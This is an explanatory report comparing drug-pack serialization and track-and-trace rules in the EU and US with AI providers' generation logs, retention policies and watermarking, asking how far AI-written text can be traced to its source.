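# What drug supply chain serialization teaches about tracing AI outputs to their source

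## How drug packs are numbered and what AI providers record

Serialization means giving every pack of a medicine its own number and recording that number in a database. The European Union, the United States, Turkey, Russia and several other countries require it for prescription drugs, mainly to keep falsified medicines out of pharmacies. A medicine is falsified if someone has misrepresented its identity, source or history. It need not infringe a trademark, so EU law treats it separately from a counterfeit, as the European Commission's *Trends in the falsification of medicinal products* (2024) explains. About one in ten medical products in low- and middle-income countries is substandard or falsified, according to an estimate in the World Health Organization's *Policy paper on traceability of medical products* (2021), a guide for national regulators.

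AI providers, meaning organisations that run models and serve the outputs to users, also keep records of individual items. They commonly keep a generation log, which stores the text a model generates, often with the prompt and details of the customer. They use some of this for billing, some to show users their past chats, and some to detect abuse. When AI-written text turns up in a fraud or a threat, an investigator might want to look it up in these logs, much as a pharmacist looks up the number on a box. How far that comparison holds depends on what each record contains and on how someone gets from the text or the box to the right record.

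### One pack, from factory to patient

Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/161* (2016), the manufacturer of a box of prescription tablets bound for an EU pharmacy begins by creating the box's product identifier, which the regulation calls a "unique identifier". This code contains a product code that identifies the drug, its strength and the pack size; a serial number of up to 20 characters; the lot number; and the expiry date. Some countries add a national reimbursement number. The U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* defines a nearly identical identifier, which combines the drug's National Drug Code with a serial number of up to 20 characters, the lot number and the expiry date.

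Within a lot, only the serial number differs from one box to the next. European manufacturers must generate it with a randomisation algorithm, and the chance of guessing a valid one must be below one in ten thousand. A falsifier who invented 1,000 serial numbers would therefore have less than a one-in-ten chance of matching even one real number.

The manufacturer then encodes the identifier in a Data Matrix, a square two-dimensional barcode, and prints the product code and serial number beside it in ordinary characters, except on very small packs. The box also gets an anti-tampering device such as a seal. A scan can confirm that a number is genuine, but WHO cautions that it cannot check the drug inside. An intact seal is therefore the only thing linking the number on the carton to the tablets in it.

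Before the manufacturer releases the box for sale, the company that holds the marketing authorisation uploads the identifier to a system of linked databases. It also uploads the manufacturer's name and address, the countries where it intends to sell the drug, and a list of the wholesalers it has appointed. National databases hold the full record. A central hub holds a copy of the main product data without the serial numbers and routes queries between countries. No database may store the same combination of product code and serial number twice.

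Verifying a pack means checking in a database that its number was issued and is still active. A wholesaler or pharmacist scans the barcode, and the system looks for an active entry with the same product code and serial number. If the national database has none, it passes the query to the hub, which forwards it to the databases of the countries where the company meant to sell the drug. If they have none either, the system shows the user an alert and flags the event as a potential falsification. Because these checks happen at a shop counter, each database must answer at least 95% of queries in under 300 milliseconds, not counting delays from the user's connection.

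The last step is decommissioning. When the pharmacist hands over the box, a scan marks its number as used, and the number cannot pass verification again unless the pharmacy reverses the step. The pharmacy can do this within ten days, at the same premises, if the patient has not received the medicine and the pack has not expired.

Decommissioning helps detect copied numbers, since a falsifier who cannot guess a randomised number can still copy a genuine one. Suppose someone prints one genuine number on 500 fake boxes, and every box, including the genuine one, eventually reaches a pharmacy that scans it. The first box scanned will pass, and the other 500 will raise alerts. The alerts show that copies exist but not which box is genuine, and the first patient may well have gone home with a fake.

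The databases must keep the identifier, along with a record of every operation on it and the user who performed it, until one year after the medicine's expiry date or five years after its release, whichever is later.

### Verification and track and trace

Verification checks whether a pack's number is valid. Track and trace means recording each change of ownership of a pack so that its whole route can be reconstructed. WHO uses "track" to mean knowing where a product is now and "trace" to mean knowing where it has been.

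The U.S. Code defines a "transaction history" as a statement covering each earlier sale of a drug, back to the manufacturer. For each sale it lists the drug, the lot, the date, and the names and addresses of the buyer and seller, so an investigator can trace the drug back one owner at a time. The European system was built around the two ends of the supply chain, which WHO describes as a "book-end" approach. According to the European Commission, the information it generates does not show where packs are. The databases log every scan, but they do not record a handover if the pack isn't scanned.

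How much of the route becomes visible therefore depends on where scans happen. There are four places where they can:

- **The factory.** The manufacturer checks that the printed code is readable and correct. A company that later repackages the drug verifies the old identifier and decommissions it if it puts on a new one.
- **The wholesaler.** In the EU, wholesalers must verify returned packs and packs that they buy from another wholesaler outside the authorisation holder's own network. They also decommission packs that they export or send for destruction. Under track and trace, each change of ownership calls for a record or a check.
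- **The pharmacy or hospital.** This is the one scan that the European design requires for nearly every pack. A hospital may do it at any time while it holds the medicine.
- **The patient.** In Nigeria and Kenya patients can check a pack themselves. Systems of this kind typically work by text message or photo, and WHO treats them as a last resort where money for anything better is lacking.

A box can thus travel from a European manufacturer through an appointed wholesaler to a pharmacy with only one scan after it leaves the factory. Scanning every box at every handover would be slow, so some manufacturers print a separate code on each shipping case and record which boxes are inside. A wholesaler can then scan the case and infer its contents. This practice, called aggregation, is reliable only if the packing record is accurate and the case is intact.

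Where the records are kept also varies. Some countries run a single national database, the EU links a set of national ones, and in the United States the companies keep their own. A checker in the United States therefore has to ask the manufacturer, which the code on the pack identifies.

### One AI output, from prompt to deletion

An AI output starts with a prompt, which a person types into a chat window or a program sends through an API (application programming interface), the channel other software uses to call a model. The request usually includes a login or secret key, so the provider can link it to an account before the model replies. The model then generates its reply in tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

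*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of methods for governing AI models while they are in use, describes how providers produce a structured usage record for each request. The record counts the tokens that went in and came out. The provider returns it to the customer with the reply, bills from it and keeps it with its request logs. An investigator would need the stored text as well, since thousands of replies have the same length. By default, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, keeps "abuse monitoring logs" of API use. The consultancy IntuitionLabs, quoting OpenAI's documentation, reports that these hold prompts and responses together with metadata such as the outputs of classifiers, the automatic filters that look for misuse.

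For people who use a chatbot directly, the provider may hold a good deal more. Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), in its version of May 18, the company collects:

- the user's name, contact details, date of birth and payment information;
- prompts and uploaded files;
- the date and time of each request;
- the network (IP) address from which it came;
- the type of browser and device, and device identifiers.

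An earlier version of the *Privacy Policy* of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, covered much the same ground and explicitly listed the model's outputs. A provider also has reason to record which model served a request. OpenAI, for example, sets separate usage limits for each model, according to Ansari. A complete entry could therefore contain the output, the prompt, the time, the model version, the account, the network address and a link to the payment details. It is harder for outsiders to tell whether it does, because privacy policies cover what a company may collect but not how it files the data or how easily its staff could search them.

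The provider's log records that a reply was generated, but not that the user later copied it into an email, a web page or a forum post.

The provider later deletes the entry, but retention periods vary. When a ChatGPT user deletes a conversation, OpenAI removes it from its systems within 30 days, with exceptions for security and legal duties. It may also keep content from accounts it has banned. It keeps API logs for up to 30 days by default. According to Ansari's survey, Google keeps data for standard abuse monitoring on its Vertex AI platform for 90 days. Since September 2025, Anthropic's retention period has been five years for the data of consumers who allow it to train on their chats. Under zero data retention, which OpenAI offers to API customers subject to its approval, a provider does not store a customer's prompts and outputs after serving them.

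This last option came under some pressure in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic required business customers to accept 30 days' data retention to use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, while OpenAI was testing a way to detect misuse without keeping the data. European drug law sets a minimum period for keeping a pack's record, whereas AI providers mostly set a maximum for the data they keep.

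### Provider, account and person

Attribution means identifying the source of an output. It can stop at the provider, the account or the person, and each level needs its own evidence.

Attribution to a provider establishes whose system generated the text. The evidence is either a matching entry in that provider's log or a mark in the text that its detector recognises. A failed search proves much less than a match, because the provider may have deleted the entry, the user may have rewritten the text, or the text may have come from somewhere else. If it came from an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, there may be no provider and no log.

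The provider can trace a matching entry to an account only if the entry is still linked to a customer identifier. Under its earlier policy, Anthropic detached flagged content from the user's ID before using it to train its safety classifiers, but reserved the right to reconnect the two to enforce its rules. If a firm builds a customer-service app on a provider's API, the provider's log may identify only the firm, and the firm's own records would be needed to find which user typed the prompt. OpenAI gives companies that buy ChatGPT for their staff logs and metadata from their workspace, so the employer can continue the search.

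The person is the hardest level to trace. The name given at sign-up may be false, and the payment card may be stolen. A network address identifies a connection, and linking it to a household usually takes the internet company's records as well. People also share accounts, and thieves take them over. Identity checks strengthen this evidence. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported that Anthropic's policy for consumer accounts provides for biometric identity verification from July 8, 2026. But even a verified account holder is only the person who probably requested the text. Someone else may have sent it to the victim, and showing who did takes evidence from outside the log, such as the email account it was sent from.

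### A number on the pack, none in the text

The first difference between the two fields is that a drug pack's number stays on the carton from the factory to the pharmacy counter, where anyone with a scanner can still read it. A reply copied out of a chat window is only text, with no serial number to look up and no product code to show which provider's database to search.

An investigator must therefore search the logged outputs for content that matches the text. One wrong character in a serial number is enough for an alert, but two texts can be mostly alike, so somebody has to decide how much similarity counts as a match. Short, conventional texts are harder to trace because a model may give the same two-line birthday greeting to many accounts. Text also has no equivalent of decommissioning. A second box with the same number is suspicious, but people often copy and forward text for good reasons.

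A genuine drug pack should always have a record, so a missing record is a warning sign. In a search of an AI provider's logs, a match is the informative result, and a missing record is ambiguous.

Providers can try to close the gap with a watermark, a hidden pattern put into content at generation that a detector can recognise later. In one common method for text, the provider uses a secret key to make the model slightly more likely to choose certain plausible tokens at each step. Readers don't notice the difference. A detector with the key counts how often the favoured tokens occur and calculates whether the total could be due to chance. The pattern is in the words themselves, so it survives copying and pasting, but it fades as someone rewrites the text, and a short passage may have too few tokens to show it.

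Signed metadata is information attached to a file that describes how the file was made. The provider signs the information with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that nobody has altered it since. This suits images, video and documents but does little for plain text, because a user who copies a paragraph out of a signed document leaves the signature behind. Signed metadata is closer to the code on a drug carton, which anyone can check as long as the carton is kept, while a watermark is closer to a mark pressed into the tablets.

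## The United States: tracing packs through companies' own databases

The Drug Supply Chain Security Act became law in the United States on November 27, 2013. It gave the industry ten years to let investigators trace any pack of prescription medicine electronically. Each company that owns a pack passes a record to the next owner and keeps a copy. Because Congress did not set up a national database, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal drug regulator, has to ask the companies where a pack has been.

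The Act covers manufacturers, repackagers, wholesalers and "dispensers", which include retail pharmacies and hospitals. From 2015, companies had to exchange records of each sale by lot, and could do so on paper. Manufacturers had until November 2017 to put product identifiers on their packs. Electronic tracing of individual packs was due to start on November 27, 2023.

### What each owner records

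Under the U.S. Code, a seller must give the buyer "transaction information" at or before each sale. This covers the drug, its strength and form, the size and number of the packages, the lot, the date, and the names and addresses of both companies. The 2023 phase adds the product identifier of every package in the sale. The seller must also supply a "transaction statement" declaring, among other things, that it is authorised to trade, that it bought the drug from an authorised company, and that it has not knowingly shipped a suspect product or given false information. A wholesaler or pharmacy may not accept ownership of a drug without these records.

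Until November 27, 2023, the seller also had to hand over the transaction history, the list of all earlier sales described in the previous section. Congress set that duty to end on the day electronic tracing of packs was due to begin. From then on, a pharmacy's records would cover only its own purchase, and an investigator would rebuild the rest of the route by asking one owner after another.

Suppose the FDA suspects a problem with a box in an Ohio pharmacy. The pharmacy has two business days to say which wholesaler sold it the box. The wholesaler then has 24 hours to say where it got the box, and the manufacturer has 24 hours to produce its own record of the sale. If the FDA asks them in turn and each uses all its time, the trace takes two business days plus 48 hours. The FDA can set other time limits where circumstances call for it. Before November 2023, wholesalers and manufacturers had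 one business day, with an outer limit of 48 hours.

The Act also restricts who can ask, and patients are not included. Federal and state officials can ask during a recall or when they are investigating a suspect product. An authorised company in the supply chain can ask when it is investigating a suspect product or helping officials with such a request.

Every company must keep its transaction records for at least six years after the sale, and its investigation records for at least six years after the investigation ends. By comparison, OpenAI keeps API logs for up to 30 days by default.

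The trail stops at the pharmacy, which does not have to create a transaction record when it hands the medicine to a patient. The pharmacy has to verify packs only when it investigates a suspect product, and then it must check at least three packs or 10% of them, whichever is greater. With 200 suspect packs, it would have to check 20.

### How the record travels

Companies need a common format if thousands of them are to exchange these records. The industry uses EPCIS (Electronic Product Code Information Services), a data standard from GS1, the organisation behind most retail barcodes. An EPCIS file is a list of events, such as packing or shipping, with the serial numbers involved and the time and place of each event. In a simple chain it works as follows:

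1. The manufacturer assigns a serial number to each box and records which boxes went into which case.
2. When it sells the case to a wholesaler, it sends a file that lists the case, the boxes inside it and the transaction information for the sale.
3. The wholesaler compares the file with the delivery, often by scanning the code on the case and inferring what is inside.
4. The wholesaler opens the case and sells twelve of the boxes to a pharmacy. It sends the pharmacy a new file with those twelve numbers, or makes the data available on a web portal.
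5. The pharmacy compares the data with the boxes that arrived and stores it.

Each step depends on work the two companies have done beforehand. According to the *EPCIS Implementation Benchmarking Survey* (2022) by the Healthcare Distribution Alliance (HDA), the trade group for drug wholesalers, the companies need a secure connection, correctly formatted data and a procedure for errors. They must also have exchanged "master data", the reference details behind the codes, such as which product or address a number stands for. A wholesaler that buys from several hundred manufacturers has to do all of this with each one.

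### How a query finds the right manufacturer

The EPCIS file describes a sale in progress, so it is less useful when a pharmacy returns an unopened box and the wholesaler wants to resell it. The Act requires the wholesaler to verify the box's product identifier first, and only the company that issued it knows for certain whether it is genuine. Manufacturers must answer such requests within 24 hours, but the wholesaler needs to reach the right one quickly for every box in a bin of mixed returns.

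In 2016, HDA formed a working group that compared nine methods of verifying returned packs. The group preferred two, one of which became the Verification Router Service. According to HDA's *Verification Router Service (VRS) Business Requirements*, the wholesaler scans the returned box and passes the data to a routing service, which uses the product code to automatically query the manufacturer's system. That system compares the serial number, lot and expiry date with the manufacturer's records and replies.

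The router finds the address in a look-up directory. According to HDA's *Verification Router Service Technical Specifications* (2024), each entry contains a 14-digit product code, the web address that should receive queries about that product, and a code for the company that owns the entry. The entry also has a start date and, where needed, an end date, and the router compares these with the expiry date on the box.

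The dates are there because a drug's owner can change. Suppose company A sells a brand of tablets to company B, which keeps the product code but stores its serial numbers in its own database. Boxes from both companies will be on the market for years. Company A might limit its entry to boxes that expire by the end of October 2020, and company B might open one for boxes that expire later. The router can then send queries about older boxes to A and queries about newer boxes to B, even though both have the same product code.

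Several technology firms run routers, and each holds a copy of the directory. When one firm changes an entry, it notifies the others, and each also fetches updates at least once a day in case it missed a notice while offline. Only the owner of a product's latest entry, or a successor the owner has named, may add a new one. Without a rule like this, a falsifier could in principle redirect queries about a drug to a server that approved everything.

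The routing can still fail. The Partnership for DSCSA Governance (PDG), an industry body that works with the FDA, has published test requirements for these systems. They include cases in which the directory has no entry for the manufacturer's database, the database does not respond, or the routing service is down (PDG, 2025). In all these cases, the wholesaler learns nothing about the box.

If the reply is "no match", the manufacturer must treat the product as suspect and investigate. A positive reply means the manufacturer issued the number on the box. The Act does not require anyone to decommission the number when a pharmacy dispenses the medicine, so a copied number can still pass verification afterwards.

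### The moving deadline

The Act's final phase took effect on schedule in November 2023, but the FDA did not enforce it. The agency had already postponed earlier phases. According to a timeline by the consultant Carl Accettura (*What's Next After FDA's DSCSA Extension?*), the FDA gave manufacturers an extra year, until November 2018, to print product identifiers. It also put off the wholesalers' duty to verify returned boxes, first from 2019 to 2020 and then for three more years.

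In August 2023 the FDA announced a one-year "stabilization period" during which it would not enforce the new tracing requirements. In June 2024 it exempted small pharmacies until November 2026 because it thought they might need longer to improve their systems (FDA, *Drug Supply Chain Security Act Exemptions*, 2024).

Everyone else still faced a deadline of November 27, 2024, and companies that expected to miss it had to apply for individual waivers. The FDA had estimated that it would receive 20 requests a year. By the end of August 2024 it had hundreds, according to a letter from HDA, the National Association of Chain Drug Stores and the National Community Pharmacists Association (HDA, NACDS and NCPA (2024)). If the FDA had handled these case by case, a pharmacy with three suppliers could have faced three overlapping waivers and would have had to work out which applied to each delivery.

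In a letter of October 9, 2024, the FDA relented and replaced the single deadline with a series of deadlines, which were later for companies further down the supply chain. These exemptions covered only companies that had set up data connections with their trading partners or could document that they had tried. In August 2026, the FDA gave small pharmacies another year.

| Type of company | Date in the Act | End of exemption | Delay |
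|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers and repackagers | November 27, 2023 | May 27, 2025 | 18 months |
| Wholesalers | November 27, 2023 | August 27, 2025 | 21 months |
| Pharmacies with 26 or more qualifying staff | November 27, 2023 | November 27, 2025 | 2 years |
| Pharmacies with 25 or fewer | November 27, 2023 | November 27, 2027 | 4 years |

FDA counts full-time employees who are licensed as pharmacists or qualified as pharmacy technicians. Under its *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act*, it counts them across the whole company that owns the pharmacy, so a small branch of a large chain does not benefit from the exemption.

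The deadline for wholesalers to verify returned boxes moved with these dates. Congress had set it for November 2019, but the last exemption didn't end until August 2025.

### What went wrong with the data

In July 2024 the chain drug stores' association told the FDA that data were accurate and complete in only 25% to 50% of cases, but accounts of its letter differ on what was counted. Regulatory Focus (2024), a trade publication, reported the figure as the share of manufacturers sending good data, while the law firm Epstein Becker Green reported it as the share of products that reached pharmacies with good data. The two shares could be quite different, because a few large manufacturers account for much of the volume.

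The wholesalers' own figures were somewhat better. According to an HDA survey cited at PDG's September 2024 meetings with the FDA, about a quarter of the packages arriving each day at a distribution centre might lack accurate data. PDG (2024) also recorded that companies typically needed several days to resolve an error. A wholesaler can't lawfully buy a drug without its record, so on these figures, up to a quarter of the supply could have been delayed if the FDA had enforced the law that November.

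PDG's surveys of companies give the longest series of figures. According to its *DSCSA Implementation Survey Results* (2025), the share of wholesalers routinely getting complete data from at least 80% of their suppliers rose from 4% in June 2024 to 93% in September 2025. Among pharmacies, the share rose from 24% to 70% over the same period.

These percentages come from small and changing groups. The first survey included 26 wholesalers, so 4% is a single company, and the last included only 16. The number of pharmacies rose from 30 to 73 between June and September 2025. PDG tried to correct for this by following the 15 organisations that answered every survey, but only two were pharmacies. The direction of change is believable, particularly for wholesalers, but the exact size of the improvement is unreliable.

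HDA's members reported a median accuracy of 98.5% for individual items in early June 2025 (Eglovitch, 2025, *Most distributors met DSCSA requirements by August deadline*). In another HDA survey, discussed on Packaging World's *Through the Line Podcast*, wholesalers had accurate data for over 93% of purchase order lines. The two numbers need not conflict, because one order line can cover many boxes, and a single bad record may make the whole line count as inaccurate.

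Even at 98.5%, 1,500 of every 100,000 boxes would lack an accurate record. Suppose, for illustration, that one box in 100,000 is falsified and that it also has a data problem. A wholesaler that set aside every box with a data problem would then hold about 1,500 genuine boxes for each fake. In theory a missing record is a warning sign, but so far in the American system the cause has much more often been a lost or misdirected file.

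The FDA and PDG held a series of public meetings in 2025, and the last of them, in September, produced a fairly detailed list of causes. PDG (2025) collected these accounts from participants without endorsing them:

- **Files that went to the wrong place or did not match the goods.** Some pharmacies reported delays affecting up to tens of thousands of prescriptions because data was missing or incomplete.
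- **Different readings of the standard.** Software vendors interpreted the GS1 rules differently, so two files could each follow EPCIS, in their makers' view, and still contain different data elements.
- **Bad barcodes.** Some manufacturers encoded the barcode incorrectly. In other cases the printed code was unreadable, or someone had set up the scanner wrongly.
- **Missing connections.** Wholesalers were still connecting to some pharmacies, which had to fetch their data from web portals in the meantime. A pharmacy with several suppliers had several portals to check.
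- **Drop shipments.** Here a wholesaler sells the drug but the manufacturer ships it straight to the pharmacy. The goods and the data take different routes, and sometimes the file never arrives or carries the wholesaler's order number, which the pharmacy can't match to its own. These are often expensive specialty drugs, such as cancer treatments.

Participants in the 2024 meetings had also complained of errors in the packing records used for aggregation. These errors can stay hidden until someone opens the cases. If a packer accidentally swaps a box in one case with a box in another, the wholesaler will scan both cases and see nothing wrong, even though each contains a box that its record does not list and is missing one that the record does list.

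To help sort out such errors, wholesalers asked pharmacies to report the serial numbers of boxes that had arrived without data. This takes the pharmacy longer but makes the missing record much easier to find. The process seems to have become faster. By September 2025, manufacturers reported that fewer than 1% of errors took more than 24 hours to fix.

Some errors probably go unnoticed. About four in ten pharmacies told PDG that they were not actively checking the quality of the data they received, and that share hardly changed between June 2024 and September 2025. A pharmacy that stores this data without checking it may still meet its duty to keep records, but an investigator could find years later that the record for a particular box is wrong.

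Some of this was still unresolved when the larger pharmacies' deadline arrived in November 2025. *Are Dispensers Ready for DSCSA?* (2025), by NADDI, an association of drug diversion investigators, reported that readiness had improved but gaps remained.

### Small pharmacies and the cost question

Congress foresaw that electronic tracing might be too expensive for the smallest pharmacies. The Act required the FDA to hire an independent consulting firm to study dispensers with 25 or fewer full-time employees. The firm was to assess whether these dispensers could readily get suitable software and hardware, whether the cost of buying, installing and maintaining it would be prohibitive, and whether it could fit into their operations. The study was due by May 2022, eight and a half years after the Act.

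The FDA launched its survey for this study in August 2026, as Pharmaceutical Commerce (2026) reported, and asked for answers by September 22. FDA staff estimated that the questionnaire would take two hours on average. By October 8, more than 500 pharmacies and other small dispensers had responded, according to NCPA's *Pharmacies speak up on DSCSA* (2026). That is a small share of the group the exemption was designed for, since there are about 18,900 independent community pharmacies. The owners who replied may also differ from those who lacked the time, although the FDA allowed consultants to answer for them.

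The study had produced no results by then. The FDA still has to publish a report for public comment and hold a public meeting, and it extended the exemption to November 2027 to leave time for both.

Without the study, there is little to go on for costs. PDG's surveys measured data and systems but not spending, and the companies' complaints to the FDA mostly describe kinds of cost without putting a price on them:

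- **Wholesalers.** HDA argued that some waivers would force its members to run two record systems side by side, one by lot and one by serial number. HDA (2024) wrote that this would mean rebuilding their information systems.
- **Larger pharmacies.** Their representatives told the FDA that they needed dedicated staff to resolve mismatches, and that this risked taking resources away from patient care.
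- **Suppliers.** Many destroy returned drugs and do not resell them, so every box that a pharmacy sends back over a data error may be a total loss.

For a wholesaler's licence, the Act calls for a bond of $100,000, or $25,000 if the wholesaler's annual gross receipts are $10 million or less. The bond is a financial guarantee, not a measure of what tracing costs. Nobody can yet say with much confidence whether a two-person pharmacy would pay a trivial sum or a ruinous one for tracing, and this is a gap in the evidence for a policy that has now exempted such pharmacies twice.

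In the meantime, small pharmacies must still trade only with authorised companies, investigate suspect products, and keep or have access to their transaction data. *A Refill on Relief*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, cites a recent warning letter as a sign that the FDA is willing to enforce the parts of the Act that the exemption leaves in place.

### Did the delays protect patients or weaken the law?

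The FDA granted the 2024 exemptions to protect access to medicines. Companies had told it that they could not correct missing or wrong data without delaying deliveries, including those of drugs already in shortage. At the September 2024 meetings, wholesalers and pharmacies added that they had limited space to quarantine boxes and would have to send many back. They also warned that patients who couldn't get a drug might turn to less safe sources, which could increase sales of the falsified medicines the law was meant to stop.

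Later events give this view some support. Manufacturers largely met their May 2025 deadline (Regulatory Focus, 2025), and most wholesalers met theirs in August. HDA's president, Chester Davis, attributed the data's high accuracy to the extra time.

The argument against the delays is that companies learned to wait for the next one. After the FDA's three-year postponement in 2020, Regulatory Focus' *Pharmaceutical trading partners lagging in exchanging electronic product information* reported on an industry survey in which 43% of respondents cited the agency's lenient enforcement as a reason for slow progress, the most common reason given. Eglovitch (2024), *Industry urges FDA to do more to help companies prepare for DSCSA*, reported that during the stabilization period HDA told the FDA some companies were putting off investment because the agency had given them no further direction. HDA had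 warned in June 2023 that moving the date without phasing in the requirements would only postpone the problems, Regulatory Focus reported at the time.

HDA seems to have been right about this. The blanket year ended with perhaps a quarter of packages lacking good data. Most of the progress that PDG measured came after the FDA had given each type of company its own date, and PDG attributed part of the high readiness in September 2025 to exemptions running out. A pharmacy cannot receive good data until its wholesaler has it, and the wholesaler depends on the manufacturer, so a single date for everyone was probably a mistake. Some delay was hard to avoid by late 2024, but the FDA could have avoided much of it by staggering the dates in 2023, when the wholesalers first asked.

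The delays also left a gap in the records. The duty to pass on a transaction history, the list of a drug's earlier owners, ended in November 2023 as planned, but the electronic tracing meant to replace it was not yet compulsory in practice. For up to two years, larger companies could lawfully sell a drug without that history and without recording the boxes' serial numbers. Small pharmacies can still buy drugs this way until November 2027. Companies must keep these records for six years, so until late 2033 an investigator who asks about a particular box may learn only its lot.

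## The European Union: checking every pack when it is dispensed

The FDA repeatedly postponed its deadlines, but the European Union started its system on schedule, on February 9, 2019, and dealt with the errors afterwards. The system stems from the Falsified Medicines Directive, which the European Parliament and the Council adopted in June 2011 because authorities were detecting more falsified medicines. The Directive protects the legal supply chain, meaning authorised manufacturers, wholesalers and pharmacies, including online pharmacies that display an official EU logo. It requires a product identifier and an anti-tampering device on prescription medicines, with a few exceptions. The consolidated regulation on EUR-Lex (2022), the EU's law database, exempts homeopathic products and medical gases from both requirements and applies both to one non-prescription drug, the heartburn medicine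 omeprazole.

Mjaanes (2025) reports in *European Medicines Verification Organisation* that the system handles 10 billion packs a year between the drug companies' uploads and the pharmacists' last scan. Mjaanes counted about 136,000 connected users, of which 124,251 were pharmacies.

### Who runs the databases and who pays

In 2015 the Commission compared having the industry, an EU body or national governments run the databases. It chose the industry because companies could extend existing pilot systems. The European Medicines Verification Organisation (EMVO), a non-profit that represents manufacturers, wholesalers, pharmacies and hospitals, runs the central hub. Similar organisations run the national databases, and government officials may hold up to a third of the seats on their boards.

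The arrangement has worked less smoothly than the European Commission expected. In its 2024 evaluation, the Commission found that disagreements among board members could block strategic decisions, and that members had sometimes fought over how to use the system's information. Contracts with the software suppliers also did not guarantee quick changes, which delayed new tools.

The companies that hold marketing authorisations pay for the databases. Slides by EMVO (2018) list a one-time fee for connecting to the hub, plus an entrance fee and an annual subscription to the national organisation in each country where the company sells. The connection fee is small for a large drug company. It was €20,000 for the partners representing the most authorisation holders, or €30,000 if they started late, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Pharma firms told they face 50% hike in fees* (2018).

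Manufacturers also have to print the codes, and wholesalers and pharmacies need scanners and software. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment* (2015) contains a forecast of the annual cost to each group:

| Who bears the cost | Forecast, € million a year |
|---|---|
| Manufacturers and repackagers, for coding packs | 51–325 |
| Wholesalers | more than 33 |
| Pharmacies, hospitals and dispensing doctors | 21–75 |
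| Databases, paid for by drug companies | 100–400 |
| Total | 205–833 |

Spread over 10 billion packs, the total is 2 to 8 cents a pack. An ordinary pharmacy would pay €270 to €530 a year.

These figures date from more than three years before the system started, and there is little to check them against. The Commission's 2024 evaluation has no cost figures. In *Wirksamkeit von securPharm bei der Bekämpfung von Arzneimittelfälschungen* (2020), a reply to questions from the Left Party in parliament, the German government said it had no detailed information on the cost of the national system or the costs to pharmacies. It saw no need to study the burden on pharmacies more closely.

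### What happens when a scan fails

When a failed scan raises an alert, the organisation that runs the database must have it investigated immediately. If the investigation confirms a falsification, the organisation must inform the national authorities, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and the Commission. According to *Safety Features*, a trade news item from the start-up period, drug companies in Germany had seven working days to check an alert before the system forwarded it to the authorities as a suspected falsification.

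Most alerts have duller explanations. The Commission, relying on EMVO, named three main causes:

- **Wrong data from the drug company.** If a lot never reached the hub, or reached it with the wrong expiry date, genuine boxes fail the check.
- **Scanner problems.** A scanner that garbles one character turns a real serial number into an unknown one.
- **Double decommissioning.** Someone in the pharmacy marks the same pack as used twice.

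In the database, each of these errors looks like a crime. The numbers from a lot that nobody uploaded look the same as invented ones. When a pharmacist scans out one pack twice, the record is the same as for a genuine box and its copy, and the system exists largely to catch copies.

In the first weeks, several member states formally advised pharmacies to dispense packs despite "unknown" error messages. In Britain, which was still part of the system, the regulator announced a flexible approach as long as the pharmacist made the normal checks and had no reason to suspect a falsification. EMVO promoted this as a "stabilisation period" and extended it several times. During this period, pharmacists who had carefully examined the packaging could still dispense a pack that had raised an alert.

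In March 2024, five years after the start, six member states still allowed this. The aim was reasonable, since a strict rule would have kept many genuine medicines from patients. But where the exception applied, the electronic check was only advisory and the decision depended on how the box looked, so the number on the box did much less to deter falsifiers who could print a convincing one. The FDA's stabilization period in the United States similarly suspended enforcement of the law, but European pharmacies were already scanning packs and could see the errors.

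### Packs that nobody scanned out

The Commission also found that in September 2023, pharmacies and hospitals were not decommissioning 26% of the medicines that carried the safety features, in breach of EU law. It could not attribute this to software.

Some pharmacists admitted that they skipped the scan. They said that scanning set off many alerts that were probably false, which interrupted their work and annoyed patients. Hospital pharmacies complained that they handle so many packs that scanning each one takes too long. In 2018, an expert group of the member states had proposed a single code for many packs of the same product, so that one scan could decommission all of them.

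Alert rates varied by country. EMVO's members had agreed on a target of less than 0.05%, but in March 2024 the rate was between 0.16% and 1.17% in seven countries, with Liechtenstein the highest. A pharmacy that scans 200 packs a day would see two or three alerts a day at 1.17%, compared with one every ten days at 0.05%.

By the Commission's own figures, only six community pharmacies remained unconnected in March 2024, down from 3,967 at the end of 2022. Yet it listed unconnected pharmacies first among its reasons for calling the system incomplete. Hospitals were further behind, with 760 of about 7,200 healthcare institutions still unconnected. By then the larger problem was probably connected users who did not scan packs.

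If a pharmacy dispenses a pack without scanning it, the pack's number stays active, and a falsifier who gets hold of the empty carton can copy the number onto a fake that will pass verification. At 10 billion packs a year, 2.6 billion numbers would stay active if 26% of packs went unscanned.

Things have improved since. Queirós's *EMVO and EMVS Update* reports that users decommissioned 90.01% of packs in December 2025 and that the alert rate had fallen to 0.08%, 56% lower than in January 2023. That implies a rate of about 0.18% in January 2023. TraceLink, a supply chain software company, reported the same rate for February 2022, so nearly all of the improvement seems to have come after 2022. But the alert rate is still above the target, and the 10% of packs not decommissioned would amount to a billion a year.

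The figures also provide little information yet about the two newest members, Greece and Italy. Both already had their own systems for numbering packs, so the EU gave them until February 9, 2025 to apply its rules. Belgium had the same option but joined with everyone else in 2019. Queirós dates Greece's entry to 2025 and Italy's to 2026, so the December 2025 figures probably leave out Italy, one of the EU's largest markets. If Italian pharmacies have the start-up problems that others had in 2019, the European alert rate could rise again for a while.

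Fimvo (2026), the Finnish verification organisation, reported a record low alert rate of about 0.01% for 2025. Finnish users make around 450,000 verifications on a typical weekday, so the whole country would have about 45 alerts a day, few enough for a small team to look at each one.

### Eleven million alerts and eleven cases

Alerts are much harder to manage for Europe as a whole. Queirós puts the volume at about 14 billion transactions a year. At an alert rate of 0.08%, that is 11.2 million alerts a year, or roughly 31,000 a day. The EMA confirmed 11 cases of falsified medicines between 2019 and the Commission's report of July 2024, about two a year. On these figures, there are around five million alerts for every confirmed case.

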